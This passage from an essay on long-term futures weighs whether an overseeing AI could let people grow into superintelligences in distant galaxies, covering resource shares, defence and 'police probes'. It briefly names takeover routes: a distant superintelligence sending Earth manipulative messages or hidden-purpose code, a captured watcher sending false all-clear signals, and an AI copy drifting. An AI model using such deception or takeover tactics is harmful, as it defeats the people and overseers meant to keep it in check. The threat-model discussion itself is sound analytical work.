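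If the woman caused vacuum decay in Andromeda, people on Earth would live normally for another 2.5 million years and then die without warning. That is much better than dying at once, but they could do nothing to save themselves. Only settlers beyond the point of no return could make this mistake without eventually destroying Earth.

Spreading out protects people from disasters that stay local, but when one disaster can destroy everyone, each additional superintelligent person makes such a disaster more likely.

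Messages travel at light speed too. A superintelligence in Andromeda could send Earth a persuasive argument for letting her take over, or a computer program with a hidden purpose. The AI could refuse all messages from her galaxy, but then it would also miss the watcher's warnings. It could perhaps accept only very short, simple messages, such as one signal a year meaning that nothing is wrong, though a captured watcher might keep sending it.

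### Suffering out of reach

Distance would not protect people whom the settlers mistreat. Ord puts the Milky Way's total light output at about 4 × 10^37 watts, enough to power 2 × 10^36 human brains. If a settler used a similar galaxy to create minds that suffered, their pain would be as bad as if they were nearby.

If settlers at a neighbouring star made others suffer, the AI would learn about it after a few years and could send help. In Andromeda, help would arrive at least five million years after the suffering began. Settlers beyond the point of no return could never endanger the Earth, but help could never reach their victims either.

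Someone who cared only about the safety of people at home might accept letting people grow far away. But an AI that cared about all conscious beings could hardly let a person go where nobody could ever check on her unless it already had very good reason to trust her, in which case she might not need to go so far.

### What would the settlers take?

Every galaxy that one person fills with machinery is a galaxy that nobody else can use. How serious this is depends partly on how many galaxies there are to share, and the two main estimates differ by a factor of about five. Ord thinks that light or a spacecraft leaving now could reach about 20 billion galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg give these lower figures for probes that set off and then coast:

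- 4.13 billion galaxies at 99% of light speed
- 762 million at 80%
- 116 million at 50%

The difference at the highest speed has two main causes. First, the expansion of space slows a coasting probe, so even one launched at 99% of light speed gets no further than about 13.3 billion light years. Ord's limit is 16.5 billion, which encloses almost twice the volume. Second, Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" galaxies, while Ord uses a later survey that found more than twice as many galaxies in the same volume. Some of the additional galaxies are small and faint, so his total overstates how much more matter there is to share.

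If ten billion people divided the reachable galaxies equally, each would get two by Ord's estimate and less than half of one by Armstrong and Sandberg's. If they could travel at only half the speed of light, 86 people would have to share each galaxy. Any of these shares would be enough for a mind vastly larger than a human's.

About seven-eighths of the galaxies in Ord's estimate lie beyond the point of no return, so neither matter nor information could come back from them, and people who stay at home could never use anything there. Settlers there would deprive only other possible settlers, so the complaint about resources is weakest where growth would endanger the Earth least. The complaint is much stronger for nearby galaxies. If one person took Andromeda, everyone who wanted to stay near the Earth would lose the largest galaxy they could reach within a million generations.

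### Could anyone hold the border?

If the settlers can come back, the AI needs some way to keep them out, but its weapons may be no better than theirs. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov argues that a superintelligence would probably discover all useful technology much faster than it could settle the universe, so civilisations that met at a border would be equally advanced. He was writing about aliens, but the same reasoning applies to settlers who had had millions of years to grow.

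A defender would then have some natural advantages, because it could prepare in advance, while an attacker would have to bring its forces across millions of light years. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that at 99% of light speed, hitting a dust grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram would release as much energy as a grenade. They use this to estimate how many probes an expedition would lose to natural dust, but a defender could also scatter dust on purpose. Suppose the AI surrounded the solar system with a shell of such grains, a hundred times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, averaging five grains per square centimetre. Fewer than one in a hundred of the smallest probes they consider, which have a cross-section of one square centimetre, would get through without a hit. The shell would need only about a fifth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres.

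Attackers could send shields ahead of their probes, or slow the probes down before they reached the dust. They could also use beams of light, which would pass straight through such a thin shell. Nobody knows whether attack or defence would have the advantage between mature civilisations, and the answer might be different for a planet than for a galaxy. A defender of a whole galaxy would have to guard billions of stars without knowing which one the attackers would choose.

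With equal technology, the side with more resources would probably win in the end, which is a serious problem for a plan that lets settlers grow without limit. If the people at home kept only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, the cluster that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda, and settlers took one in a thousand of the other galaxies in Ord's estimate, the settlers would have about 20 million galaxies. The AI would then have far less energy than the settlers, and would lose the large advantage over everyone who grew that had kept the secured world safe.

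To prevent this, the AI would have to claim most of the reachable universe or limit how much the settlers could take. Under a limit, they wouldn't be free to grow as they liked, however far away they lived.

### If the AI goes too

Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group could flee so fast, and in such an unexpected direction, that nobody would ever catch it. In their account, the best way for a civilisation to prevent such an escape is to send "police probes" to most of the reachable galaxies first. The probes could wait unobtrusively and act only if someone did something forbidden.

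Armstrong and Sandberg examine designs with very small payloads in which launching probes to every reachable galaxy would take at most about six hours of the Sun's output. Because launches need so little energy, escape would be hard to prevent. A person with a ten-billionth of half the Sun's output could launch one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 5-kilogram probes about every five minutes. An AI that forbade growth at home would therefore have reason to send out its police probes early, even if it had no other use for distant galaxies.

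A police probe powerful enough to stop a superintelligence would have to be something like a copy of the overseeing AI. If one already governs the galaxy where the woman settles, it can cap her growth, inspect her computers and protect anyone she creates, just as the original could at home. Most of the safety would then come from these rules rather than from distance, so it isn't obvious why she had to leave.

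Distance would still add some protection if the copy failed. A superintelligence that defeated the AI on Earth would control everything at once, whereas one that defeated the copy in Andromeda would still have to cross 2.5 million light years. Ord makes a similar point about the far future, when groups of galaxies can no longer reach one another. A disaster in one group could not then spread to the others, which might allow each group "much more liberty" in how it was run. For the same reason, the AI might reasonably permit riskier growth in remote places, as long as it could still protect the people there.

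A copy of the AI could also change over billions of years. It would make decisions without advice from home, and any correction sent to Andromeda would arrive 2.5 million years out of date. Armstrong and Sandberg think sending probes directly to their destinations would reduce this risk, because no colony would be more than about two steps removed from the original civilisation. But even a copy that was perfect at the start would have a very long time in which to go wrong.

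A speaker on an 80,000 Hours podcast suggests that people should decide on any rules they want all their descendants to follow before they scatter too widely to coordinate. They would have to do this before even the first expedition leaves, since no one could be sure of catching it later to add a rule they had overlooked.

Growing far away would be of little use to some people. The woman could hear her music in Andromeda as well as anywhere, but she would wait five million years for her daughter to answer a letter. Someone who wanted to grow to check the overseeing AI's work would have to do it near the people who needed the results.
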